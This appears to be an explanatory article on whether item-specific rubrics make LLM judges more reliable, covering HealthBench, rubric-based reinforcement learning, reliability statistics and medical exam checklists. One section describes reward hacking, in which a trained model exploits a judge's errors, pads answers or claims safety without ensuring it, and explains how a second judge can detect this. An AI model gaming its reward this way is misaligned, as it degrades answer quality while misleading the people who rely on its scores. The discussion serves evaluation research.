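# Do item-specific grading rubrics make AI judges more reliable or more exploitable?

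## What is an item-specific rubric, and how does an AI judge use it?

An item-specific rubric is a list of grading criteria written for a single question. Examination boards have long used such lists to mark written answers. AI developers now use them too, with a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) as the examiner. The model reads the question, an answer and the rubric, and decides which criteria the answer meets. Developers use the scores to compare finished models and train new ones.

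The *judge* is the language model that applies the rubric; papers also call it a grader, a verifier or an autorater. A *criterion* is a single statement in the rubric, which the judge marks as met or not met, or scores on a scale. Some judges also receive a *reference answer*, an official or expert answer to compare with the one they are grading.

### Between an overall impression and an answer key

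Some questions have only one right answer, and the marker just has to match it. Ofqual, England's examinations regulator, gives the example of naming the capital of Finland in its *Review of Quality of Marking Interim Report* (2013). At the other extreme, the marker reads the whole answer and gives it a single grade based on general impression, called an *overall rating*. AI judges can work this way too. In one of the set-ups that *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested, the judge saw only a question and an answer and gave a rating from 1 to 10.

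An item-specific rubric sits between these. In exam marking, it is most similar to what Ofqual calls a points-based mark scheme, which lists the statements that deserve credit and gives a mark for each one the marker finds. ("Mark scheme" is the British term and "rubric" the American one; AlphaPlus' *Standardisation methods, mark schemes, and their impact on marking reliability* (2014) treats them as the same thing.) *The usefulness of detailed marks within the levels of levels-based mark schemes* (Macinska and Benton, 2020) describes the purpose as getting all markers to follow the same instructions and, as far as possible, reach the same judgements.

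Gunjal and colleagues express an exact check against an answer key mathematically as a rubric with one criterion, "the answer matches the correct one", and a weight of 1. Adding criteria lets a rubric cover answers that can be good or bad in several ways, but deciding whether a paragraph meets a criterion usually takes more interpretation than matching a word.

Ofqual notes that points-based mark schemes usually treat every point as equal, so a candidate can sometimes reach full marks while leaving out a key part of the answer. Candidates can also do well by writing down everything that comes to mind, relevant or not. AI rubrics weight each criterion by importance, which addresses the first problem, but weights alone do not address the second.

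### One question, two rubrics

A *generic rubric* applies the same criteria to many questions. Gunjal and colleagues' generic criteria included conciseness and correct information.

In an invented example, a user on a blood thinner asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The answer warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, suggests paracetamol (acetaminophen) instead, and advises checking with a pharmacist. It is short and nothing in it is false, so it gets full marks on those two generic criteria. An item-specific rubric for the same question, also invented, might read as follows.

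| Criterion | Weight | Verdict on this answer | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the bleeding risk | +5 | Met | 5 |
| Names an alternative painkiller and its daily limit | +3 | Not met (no limit) | 0 |
| Advises asking a pharmacist or doctor | +2 | Met | 2 |
| Recommends ibuprofen without a warning | −4 | Avoided | 4 |

With the item-specific rubric, the judge catches the missing daily limit, which the generic rubric had no criterion for. The judge also needs less medical knowledge. It has to know how blood thinners and ibuprofen interact to decide whether an answer "contains correct information", but it mostly just has to read the answer to decide whether it "states the bleeding risk". Whoever writes the rubric has to supply that knowledge instead, and work out in advance what a good answer to each question would contain.

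### From verdicts to a score

A judge can see all the criteria together and give one rating from 1 to 10, doing the weighing itself. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation. In explicit aggregation the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion and a formula combines them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, state the formula in a form that handles both merits and faults:

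**score = (weights of positive criteria met + absolute weights of negative criteria avoided) ÷ (sum of all absolute weights)**

For the ibuprofen answer this gives (5 + 2 + 4) ÷ (5 + 3 + 2 + 4) = 11/14, or 0.79. The score always lies between 0 and 1.

This formula awards points for avoiding a fault, so a blank answer gets 4/14, or 0.29. The medical benchmark HealthBench instead subtracts points for faults and divides by the positive points alone (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026, *JHealthBench-L*). The ibuprofen answer would then score 7/10, the blank one 0, and an answer that only recommended ibuprofen −0.4. For any single question, the two formulas rank answers the same way because one is a rescaling of the other. But the numbers are not interchangeable, so two papers that both report "a rubric score" may not be comparable.

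### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, brought item-specific rubrics to AI evaluation on a large scale. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. The systematic review *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* reports that the physicians came from 60 countries, but *Dissecting HealthBench* found that 85% of the conversations are in English. Most of the conversations are synthetic, written by language models rather than real patients.

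Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the reply. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), which used HealthBench to grade the AI summaries in Google's search results, quotes two criteria: +7 for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and −8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin (a blood thinner) after a missed one. About 30% of the criteria in its sample described content to avoid. Every criterion belongs to one of five categories (accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following), so developers can see where a model loses points.

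The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, grades one criterion at a time. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reprints its instructions. The judge receives the conversation and one criterion, and returns a short explanation with a verdict of true or false, so grading a reply against 11 criteria takes 11 calls. If a criterion has several parts, the reply must satisfy all of them, which is why mentioning paracetamol without a daily limit earned no points in the example above. But the reply doesn't have to include every example a criterion gives. If the criterion mentions side effects "such as" nausea and vomiting, the reply can meet it without listing both.

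Negative criteria need some care because "true" means that the fault is present. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a clinician describes a haemophilia patient who is still bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling. The reply recommended fluids (+7) but never told the clinician to call for emergency help. It therefore missed the 10 points for calling help early and also received −10 on a separate criterion for failing to direct the user to emergency care. It missed another 8 points for a specific drug dose, so it scored −3 out of a possible 25 on these four criteria. A rubric writer can thus penalise one mistake twice by listing it both as a missing merit and as a fault.

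Agnoli and colleagues rechecked GPT-4.1 as a judge on 3,000 examples that physicians had also graded. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.681 against one another. The judge therefore agreed with physicians at least as closely as they agreed with each other, but the physicians themselves often differed over whether a reply met a criterion.

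### Measuring a model and training one

HealthBench is used to measure finished models and report their scores. Flathers and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all cited it in their 2026 documentation of new models. A successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases built on clinicians' queries. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports its scores with an adjustment for length, because a response's length can affect an automated grade.

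In July 2025 Gunjal and colleagues put rubric scores to another use, training models. Developers already trained models on scores in mathematics and programming, where software can check a final answer or run a test. Software can't check medical advice or most other open-ended writing this way, but a rubric score can stand in for the check.

The method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and the judge scores each one. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. Over thousands of prompts, the model increasingly produces whatever earns a high score.

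In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, judged them. There were roughly 20,000 prompts in medicine and as many in science, too many for physicians to write criteria by hand, so Gunjal and colleagues had stronger language models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from a reference answer. Each criterion had a label, which the researchers converted to a weight: 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for avoiding a "pitfall".

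Researchers have since commonly had models write the criteria, and some publish the prompts they use. The prompt in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) requires yes-or-no criteria that fit the particular case, do not overlap, and each measure one thing. The painkiller criterion in the ibuprofen example would fail the last requirement because it combines a drug and a dose. Commercial developers also appear to train on rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for four Chinese model families, Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though the reports often document the practice only in part.

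When a judge is used to measure models, its random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of verdicts, and a judge that is too strict with every model may still rank them correctly. Flathers and colleagues found that three judges of differing severity put 20 models in nearly the same order. When a judge is used in training, the model changes in response to the score, so it can learn to trigger mistakes that the judge consistently makes in its favour. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that the model learns to pass the rubric as this particular judge applies it, which is not the same as learning to give good answers. A rubric fixed in advance can also miss bad behaviours that appear only during training.

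### Reliability, validity and reward hacking

*Reliability* is how consistent scores remain when something that should not matter changes, such as the judge, the occasion, or the sample of questions. *Validity* is how well scores reflect the quality they are supposed to measure.

Scores can be reliable without being valid, because a judge can apply a wrong criterion the same way every time. Hisada and colleagues adapted part of HealthBench for Japan and found that some translated criteria still assumed foreign healthcare. One example gave the emergency service as SAMU, on 191 or 192, but a caller in Japan needs 119.

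The ibuprofen rubric has a gap of this kind. Suppose an answer warns about ibuprofen, recommends aspirin instead, gives the correct daily limit for aspirin, and advises talking to the pharmacist. If the rubric is read literally, the answer meets all three positive criteria and avoids the fault, so it scores 14/14. But aspirin also raises the risk of bleeding in someone on a blood thinner, so the advice would be dangerous even if ten judges agreed on the perfect score.

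If that answer turns up only in a test, one score is wrong, but if it turns up in training, the algorithm makes similar answers more likely. This is called *reward hacking*. The model raises its training score while its answers get worse on the quality the score is meant to measure, and this can happen without any intention on the model's part. Shan and Shao describe cruder forms, such as padding an answer to look complete, or writing that safety has been ensured without doing anything to ensure it.

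Mahmoud and colleagues look for reward hacking by using two judges. The *training judge* gives the scores that train the model, and a stronger *reference judge* (in their case a panel of three models) only checks the results. If both apply the same rubric and the training judge's scores rise faster, the model has probably learned to exploit the training judge's errors. This check could miss the aspirin answer, because a stronger judge that reads the same criteria literally would also give it full marks. Catching it requires a judge that rates the whole answer without the rubric.

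## How is the reliability of a judge measured?

Researchers measure a judge's reliability with several coefficients. On most of them, 1 means perfect consistency and 0 means no consistency beyond chance. The coefficients differ in what they count as error, so the same verdicts can score high on one and low on another.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is the share of verdicts on which two judges agree. It comes out high whenever both judges mark nearly everything as met, however carelessly they read. Cohen's kappa measures how much better than chance they do. In an invented example, two judges each give 100 verdicts:

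| | Judge B: met | Judge B: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: met | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Judge A: unmet | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85. But judge A marks 88% as met and judge B 87%, so if both had handed out verdicts at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 78% (0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.7812). Kappa removes that share:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

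Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.7812) ÷ (1 − 0.7812), or about 0.31. If the 85 agreements had been 43 met and 42 unmet, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.70.

The lower figure reflects real disagreement, even though the verdicts are lopsided. In 20 cases at least one judge marked the criterion as unmet, and the judges agreed on only five of those. If a rubric is meant to identify what an answer lacks, these judges are not applying it consistently.

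*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports kappa for real item-specific rubrics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded three AI research systems on ResearcherBench, which has 65 research questions and 931 criteria in total. The two judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. Agreement was lower than in the invented example, but kappa was higher because chance agreement was only about 54%.

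For criteria on a scale, a weighted kappa counts small disagreements less than large ones. With quadratic weights, a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement. In another of Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label exactly 38–58% of the time on four scaled criteria, but was within one step 85–93% of the time. Its weighted kappa for naturalness was 0.72. On factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, it matched the label 87% of the time, with an ordinary kappa of 0.64. The higher kappa for naturalness doesn't mean the model judged it better, because the two kinds of kappa weight disagreements differently.

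Krippendorff's alpha measures much the same thing as kappa, but also works with more than two judges, missing verdicts, and different kinds of scale. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the invented verdicts, alpha is 0.32.

Alpha can be low even when raters almost always agree. In *BenchBench* (2026), two people checked 146 AI-written test questions for fatal flaws and agreed on 97.3% of them, yet alpha was 0.32. They flagged five questions between them, and the agreement figure implies that they agreed on only one of those. With so few flaws, one or two different verdicts would have changed alpha a lot, so it is a poor guide to how well the pair would agree on a set with more flawed questions.

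### Scores on a scale, and the spread of the answers

When judges give numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. Suppose judge A scores three answers 4, 6 and 8, and judge B scores them 3, 5 and 7. Both rank the answers identically, but judge B is always a point stricter. The consistency version of the ICC ignores this difference in severity and is 1. The absolute-agreement version counts it as error and is 0.89.

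Absolute agreement matters if there is a fixed pass mark. Consistency is enough for ranking models that all face the same judge. Differences in severity can also be very small: *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that the identity of the judge accounted for 0.2% of score variance when judges had the official marking standard. (Many-facet Rasch models, common in examination research, estimate each judge's severity directly.)

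The ICC also depends on how much the answers vary in quality, so the same judge can look less reliable on a set of similar answers than on a mixed one. If a judge's errors have a variance of 1 and the true quality of the answers has a variance of 4, the ICC is 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. If the judge makes the same errors on answers whose true quality has a variance of only 1, the ICC falls to 0.5. This effect, called *restriction of range*, applies to every coefficient that divides real differences by total variation.

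### Can one judge's verdicts show that judge's reliability?

Kappa, alpha and the ICC all need at least two sets of verdicts. KR-20, the twentieth formula in a 1937 paper by Kuder and Richardson, needs only one. It measures whether the criteria in a rubric rank answers consistently, so that an answer that meets one criterion tends to meet the others:

**KR-20 = K ÷ (K − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) ÷ variance of total scores)**

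Here K is the number of criteria and p is the share of answers that meet a given criterion. If meeting one criterion is unrelated to meeting the rest, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the p(1 − p) terms and KR-20 is 0. The formula is attractive because a team can compute it from verdicts it already has, without human labels, but it has no term for the judge.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested what happens when people treat reliability as a property of the judge. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had its own checklist of ten elements, and each answer contained a random subset of them, word for word. Zhu often replaced a missing element with a decoy sentence on the same subtopic. Because the answers were constructed this way, Zhu knew the correct verdict on every element.

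The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It returned usable output for 180 of the answers and was wrong on 4.72% of their elements.

KR-20 was 0.522 on the judge's verdicts and 0.523 on the correct ones, so even a perfect scorer would get a mediocre figure. Each element was present in about 55% of answers, so the ten p(1 − p) terms in the formula add up to about 2.47. The correct totals had a standard deviation of 2.16, so their variance was 4.67. KR-20 for the correct verdicts is therefore 10/9 × (1 − 2.47 ÷ 4.67), or about 0.52. This figure results from how Zhu put the answers together, so it isn't evidence that Haiku was a poor judge.

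The near-exact match was partly luck. Zhu calculated that random errors at Haiku's rates would have lowered KR-20 to 0.470 on average. Haiku's errors clustered within particular answers and questions, which raised KR-20 again. A judge's mistakes can therefore make it look more consistent. With only 13 questions left after unusable output was excluded, the data can't rule out a difference of 0.05 in either direction.

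In simulations, Zhu held the error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers varied. When every answer had the same chance of containing each element, KR-20 was 0.01. When some answers contained few elements and others nearly all of them, it was 0.68. KR-20 was 0.451 for a judge that erred on 10% of elements, and 0.457 for a judge that erred on 20% but graded a more varied set of answers.

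Two statistics for pass-or-fail decisions had a similar problem. With a pass mark of five elements, Haiku made the correct decision for 92.8% of the answers. The dependability index, a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, was 0.60 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.54 for the correct verdicts. Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.81 and 0.78, respectively. It treats the ten elements as a sample from a larger pool and counts chance variation in that sample as error, so even a perfect scorer gets less than 1.

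The error rates against the correct verdicts were much more informative. Haiku accepted 10.4% of absent elements and rejected only 0.1% of present ones, so a team would know that it was passing too many answers. For example, it credited an answer about how a refrigerator works with saying that the liquid passes through an expansion valve, though the answer never mentioned a valve. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so the team would also know which lines to rewrite.

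These rates probably understate the errors on a realistic rubric, because spotting a sentence copied from the checklist is easier than judging free prose. If the 30 unusable outputs counted as wrong on every element, the error rate would be 18.3%.

Zhu concludes that a claim about the judge needs either correct labels or a design that varies the scorer, for instance by rewording its instructions. Running the same prompt twice isn't enough. In an earlier pilot, a judge gave each of 20 answers the same score both times, for a coefficient of 1.000, but a consistently wrong judge would have got the same coefficient.

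But measuring reliability by rewording takes more than a few versions. In Zhu's simulated studies with three wordings, the coefficient mostly ranged from 0.67 to 0.99, even though every study simulated the same judge.

### Does a reliability below 0.7 mean a model can't judge?

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, did vary the prompt. They gave seven judges four versions of each scoring prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, treats the quality of each answer as a hidden quantity and estimates it from the four scores. They then calculated:

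**marginal reliability = variance of estimated quality ÷ (variance of estimated quality + average uncertainty of the estimates)**

They used the conventional minimum acceptable value of 0.7 and wrote that a low value suggests a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge".

Zhu objects to that reading. Varying the prompt adds information about the judge, but the numerator is still the spread of the answers, so similar answers lower the coefficient for any judge.

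Choi and colleagues' own results support the objection. All seven judges scored between 0.34 and 0.53 when rating whether a chatbot's reply was understandable, a yes-or-no criterion. The same judges scored between 0.79 and 0.86 when rating the coherence of replies from the same dataset on a three-point scale. It seems unlikely that all seven are fundamentally incapable of the first task but fine at the second. A two-point scale carries less information, and the replies may also have varied little in understandability.

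GPT-4o's result for naturalness rose from 0.57 on a three-point scale to 0.95 on a five-point scale, which is even harder to explain as a fixed inability. Choi and colleagues recommend trying a different rating scale when reliability is low. This is good advice, but it rests on the assumption that the judge may not be the problem.

The coefficient is more useful for comparing judges on the same answers and scale. GPT-4o had a coefficient of 0.84 when rating the helpfulness of replies in another dataset, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini had 0.67. Both rated the same replies, so the replies alone can't explain the gap. But the judge with the higher coefficient may not be the more accurate one, given Zhu's result on clustered errors.

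### Separating the sources of error

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced in 1963, estimates several sources of error at once. Researchers have several judges score several models on the same questions, then split the variation in scores into *variance components*, one for each source. From these they can calculate how reliable the scores would be with a different number of questions or judges.

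Take an invented benchmark scored out of 100, with these components:

- **Model, 4.** Real differences in the models' average quality.
- **Model by question, 30.** Some models do relatively well on some questions and badly on others.
- **Model by judge, 0.5.** A judge may favour the style of a particular model.
- **Residual, 10.** Everything else, including verdicts that change from run to run.

Question difficulty and judge severity don't appear, because they cancel out when models are compared. The formula is:

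**coefficient = model ÷ (model + model by question ÷ questions + model by judge ÷ judges + residual ÷ (questions × judges))**

| Questions | Judges | Error variance | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1.30 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

Adding two judges raises the coefficient almost as much as adding 150 questions, and takes 150 scores per model instead of 200. The last row shows a limit on how far adding questions can raise the coefficient. The model-by-judge term depends only on the number of judges, so with one judge the coefficient can never exceed 4 ÷ 4.5, or 0.89.

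In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured this ceiling on real benchmarks using about 350,000 judgments. Nine judges used one generic rubric to score 42 systems (models under different prompts) from 0 to 5. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 chatbot questions, the ceiling for a single judge was 0.60, so adding more questions could not have raised its reliability to the conventional threshold of 0.8.

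The panel included an outdated judge and a deliberately weak one. With only the six current models, the ceiling rose to 0.80 on MT-Bench and to between 0.83 and 0.93 on three other sets of questions. Like KR-20, the figure depends on more than the judge itself; here it also depends on which judges count as possible replacements.

The scoring instructions mattered as well. When Anand switched to MT-Bench's own instructions, a 1–10 scale and reference answers for some questions, the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 with 30 questions fell from 18 to 3. These changes were made together, so the result doesn't show which one helped.

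Asking judges which of two answers was better raised the ceiling to 0.99, but a system then won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

Anand also converts error variance into the smallest difference between two models that a benchmark can reliably detect, 1.96 × √(2 × error variance). In the invented example with 50 questions and one judge, this difference is 3.2 points, though the models' true averages have a standard deviation of only 2. All 17 published improvements that Anand found on MT-Bench were smaller than the smallest difference one judge could reliably detect with its 80 questions.

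All of this concerns comparisons between models. When a developer reports a score on its own, the judge's severity no longer cancels out. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences in severity between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a model's overall MT-Bench score, because the noise from individual questions had largely averaged out.

Human examiners' time usually limits how many scores a study can collect. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that with AI judges, extra questions, prompt wordings and repeat runs all use model calls, so a team can trade them off within one budget. It recommends first running a small pilot with a broad set of plausible judges.

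### Human and AI scorers on the same essays

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applies the method to the AP Chinese exam, which American students take for college credit. Thirty students each wrote two stories and two email replies. Two trained human raters and seven AI models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6. The AI models received the official rubric and sample answers for each task. In this study, students take the place of the models being graded, and tasks take the place of questions.

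| Variance component | Human, stories | Human, emails | AI, stories | AI, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.286 | 0.504 | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Task | 0.090 | 0.103 | 0.037 | 0.000 |
| Rater | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.036 | 0.000 |
| Student by task | 0.093 | 0.297 | 0.130 | 0.433 |
| Student by rater | 0.059 | 0.054 | 0.094 | 0.021 |
| Task by rater | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.070 | 0.188 |
| Residual | 0.068 | 0.088 | 0.311 | 0.396 |

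The AI raters' residual was more than four times as large as the humans', which means they disagreed much more about which student had written the better text. They differed less in overall severity (the "rater" row), so they might look more reliable on that measure alone. With two tasks of each type and two raters, the coefficient for the combined score was 0.81 for humans and 0.71 for AI.

Song and colleagues also show that measured reliability depends heavily on whether the tasks are treated as fixed. A common check is to correlate two raters' scores on a single task, which gives 0.65 for AI raters on the emails. This check treats the student-by-task component as real signal, since the only aim is to rank students on that one email. If the aim is to measure how well students write emails in general, the same component is error. The coefficient for one rater and one task then drops from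 0.65 to 0.29 for AI raters and from 0.85 to 0.54 for human raters.

One human and two AI raters together were more reliable than three AI raters. On the emails, however, one human and one AI rater did better than one human and two AI raters, because averaging three scores equally gives the human's score only a third of the weight.

Anand found the opposite, with AI judges disagreeing less than humans. On a set of news summaries, disagreement between raters over which system was better, relative to the real differences between systems, was 0.07–0.13 for AI judges, 0.34 for human experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. The AP Chinese study compared trained examiners applying an official standard with AI models, some of which were already old in 2025. Its estimates are also rough because it had only 30 students and two human raters. The two studies don't establish whether humans or AI judges are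 more reliable in general.

### When every question has its own rubric

Anand could estimate the components cleanly because every question had the same rubric. Item-specific rubrics are what statisticians call *nested*, meaning that each belongs to one question. With only one rubric per question, the effect of the rubric can't be separated from the effect of the question. If models score badly on question 12, the question may be hard, or its rubric may require something that a good answer doesn't need. If one model does unusually badly there, it may have a real weakness, or the rubric may leave out the valid approach it took. Adding judges doesn't help, because they all read the same rubric.

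*CyclicJudge* hints at how much this might matter. On MindEval, a benchmark of simulated therapy sessions that applies the same rubrics throughout, the variance between scenarios was one to two orders of magnitude lower than on MT-Bench. But the two benchmarks differ in many other ways, including how similar their scenarios are, so this comparison doesn't measure rubric error.

Separating the two requires several rubrics for the same question. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, collected three for each of 100 programming tasks. An AI agent wrote each rubric independently after exploring the code, typically with about ten yes-or-no criteria. GPT-5.4 then used the rubrics to score patches (code changes) that various AI systems had submitted as solutions.

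When the judge scored the same patch five times with the same rubric, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across the three rubrics, the standard deviation was 0.081, about four times as large. Rankings of four patches for the same task also varied more between rubrics. Their agreement, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.96 between repeated runs with one rubric but only 0.73–0.75 between rubrics. Testing only whether the judge gave the same score twice with one rubric would have missed most of the inconsistency.

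The same agent wrote all three rubrics from the same instructions, so these differences come only from chance variation in what it wrote. Rubrics from different authors might well have produced larger differences. Averages over many tasks varied less. With each set of rubrics, a patch that passed the software tests had a probability between 0.82 and 0.84 of outscoring one that failed.

If developers only want to know how reliably their benchmark ranks models, they don't need several rubrics per question, because they can count variation from rubrics and questions together as error. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) handles a similar problem on leaderboards for AI agents this way, leaving variation it can't separate in the error term.

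Suppose that 10 of the 30 units of model-by-question variance in the invented benchmark actually come from the rubrics. With one judge, writing three rubrics for each of the 50 questions would raise the coefficient from 0.75 to 0.79. Writing one rubric for each of 150 questions would raise it to 0.84, because adding questions averages out the quirks of both the questions and the rubrics, while adding rubrics to the same questions averages out only the rubrics' quirks.

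That only works if the faults differ from one rubric to the next. If one model writes all the rubrics and always rewards long lists of precautions, for example, adding more questions will not remove the advantage this gives to models that write such lists. Like the model-by-judge term, this advantage sets its own ceiling on reliability. Three rubrics from the same writer would also share the fault, so detecting it requires rubrics from different writers or a check against something other than a rubric.

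Differences between rubrics can't average out when a judge scores only one answer. Gerek and colleagues found that scores for the same patch differed by about 0.11 on average from one rubric to another, and they advise comparing raw scores only between patches that the judge scored with the same rubric. If one question's answer scores 0.8 and another's scores 0.7, the gap may come entirely from the different criteria.

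## What did tailored rubrics do in human examinations?

Human markers usually agree more closely when the rubric is written for the specific task. In a 2007 review of research on educational rubrics, Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby found that scoring was most reliable when a rubric was topic-specific and analytic (meaning that the marker scores each criterion separately), especially if the markers also had sample answers or training. They did not find that a rubric by itself makes scores valid. Reddy and Andrade likewise concluded in *A review of rubric use in higher education* that rubrics can lead raters to interpret students' work in fairly similar ways, and they asked researchers to pay more attention to validity.

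Many educators still advise against task-specific rubrics, mainly because such rubrics are little use for teaching. James Popham, an education researcher at UCLA, made this case in *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997). One of his examples is a test question that showed a cross-section of a vacuum flask and asked which materials people had to invent before such flasks could be widely used. Every criterion in the rubric concerned that one picture. Popham accepted that criteria like these probably let markers work faster and agree more often, but argued that teachers can't plan lessons around them. He was just as critical of criteria so general that they describe a very good answer only as very good. He wanted rubrics with three to five criteria, each describing a teachable part of a skill and applying to many similar tasks.

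A 2018 review of 51 rubrics from higher education favours generic rubrics for a similar reason. A rubric for a single essay may list the passages a student should quote, so the teacher can't hand it out without giving away the answer. A generic criterion, such as using relevant evidence from the text, can be shared in advance and used again. The review found no relationship between the type of rubric and the results studies reported, but only three of the 51 were task-specific, so it could hardly have detected one.

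These objections matter less when a rubric is only used for scoring. But the education writer Alfie Kohn argues in *The Trouble with Rubrics* that people can agree on a grade just because they have all accepted someone else's narrow criteria, and this objection applies to scoring too. Grant Wiggins, another education specialist, suggests a test for this in *Making Assessment Meaningful with Rubrics*: if a student can score highly on every criterion and still do the task badly, the criteria are wrong. The ibuprofen rubric fails this test because an answer that recommended aspirin got full marks.

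It is harder to say how often real rubrics fail. *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics* (Panadero and Jonsson, 2020) examined 27 publications that criticised rubrics and found that, with a few exceptions, the evidence behind the criticisms was neither direct nor strong. Several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience. Medical schools have better evidence, because they have often scored the same performances with and without a task-specific list.

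### A checklist for every station

In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which Ronald Harden and colleagues described in 1975, candidates move through a series of timed stations that typically last about 10 to 15 minutes each. They might question an actor playing a patient at one station and stitch a wound on a model at the next. An examiner watches and marks each performance.

Each station has its own checklist. A panel of experts usually agrees on the items. Under examination guidelines, each item should be an action that an examiner can observe and mark as done or not done. Most of the practice-station checklists described in *Development of a Novel Web-Based Tool to Enhance Clinical Skills* had 30 to 40 items, but other checklists are much shorter.

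The main alternative to a checklist is an overall rating. Some examiners give one grade for the whole performance, while others fill in a few broad scales, such as communication and clinical competence. The same scales can usually be used at every station. A checklist is both more specific to the task and more finely divided than a rating, so most comparisons of the two formats can't show which difference caused a result.

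A 2015 systematic review pooled the results of 45 studies that used both formats to assess health professionals in simulations. These are its averages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Checklist | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability between raters | 0.81 (0.75–0.85) | 0.78 (0.71–0.83) |
| Reliability across stations | 0.69 (0.56–0.77) | 0.80 (0.73–0.85) |

Reliability between raters is high if two examiners who watch the same performance give similar scores. Reliability across stations is high if candidates who do well at one station also tend to do well at the others. A checklist can have high reliability between raters but lower reliability across stations.

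Suppose a candidate questions a patient with chest pain and covers 18 of 20 checklist items. At the next station the patient has a rash, and the candidate misses nine of 20 items, including questions about travel, pets and new medicines. Two examiners at each station might agree on every item, but the candidate's score still depends heavily on the station. If both interviews were well organised and considerate, the examiners might give each an overall rating of 4 out of 5.

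However, scores may be consistent across stations because a candidate's confident manner impresses every examiner, whether or not the medicine is right. A drop from 18 to 11 may also be informative if the candidate knows less about rashes. The confidence intervals for reliability across stations overlap slightly, so the size of the advantage for overall ratings is uncertain.

### Where the difference comes from

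Read, Bell and colleagues (2015), in *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine*, estimated the variance components for both formats. Twelve raters watched videos of 12 veterinary students at four stations: haltering a cow, bandaging a horse, suturing skin, and putting on a surgical gown and gloves. They completed a checklist of 8 to 40 items, then rated six to eight broader aspects of the performance on five-point scales. Six of the raters had experience of marking OSCEs. These are the main components for those six, with scores expressed as percentages:

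| Variance component | Checklist | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 47.2 | 88.1 |
| Rater | 15.3 | 55.2 |
| Student by station | 36.8 | 36.6 |
| Residual | 99.4 | 113.0 |

With six raters and four stations, the overall coefficient was 0.76 for checklists and 0.86 for ratings. Ratings were more reliable because they spread the students further apart. The student-by-station component was almost identical, meaning that students' relative performance varied about as much from station to station under both methods. Read and colleagues explain that a yes-or-no checklist can give the same marks to a student who completes every step quickly and one who needs several attempts. The ratings also covered time and economy of movement.

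This coefficient leaves out differences in rater severity, which were much larger with the ratings (55.2 against 15.3). Those differences could decide who passes if different candidates face different examiners.

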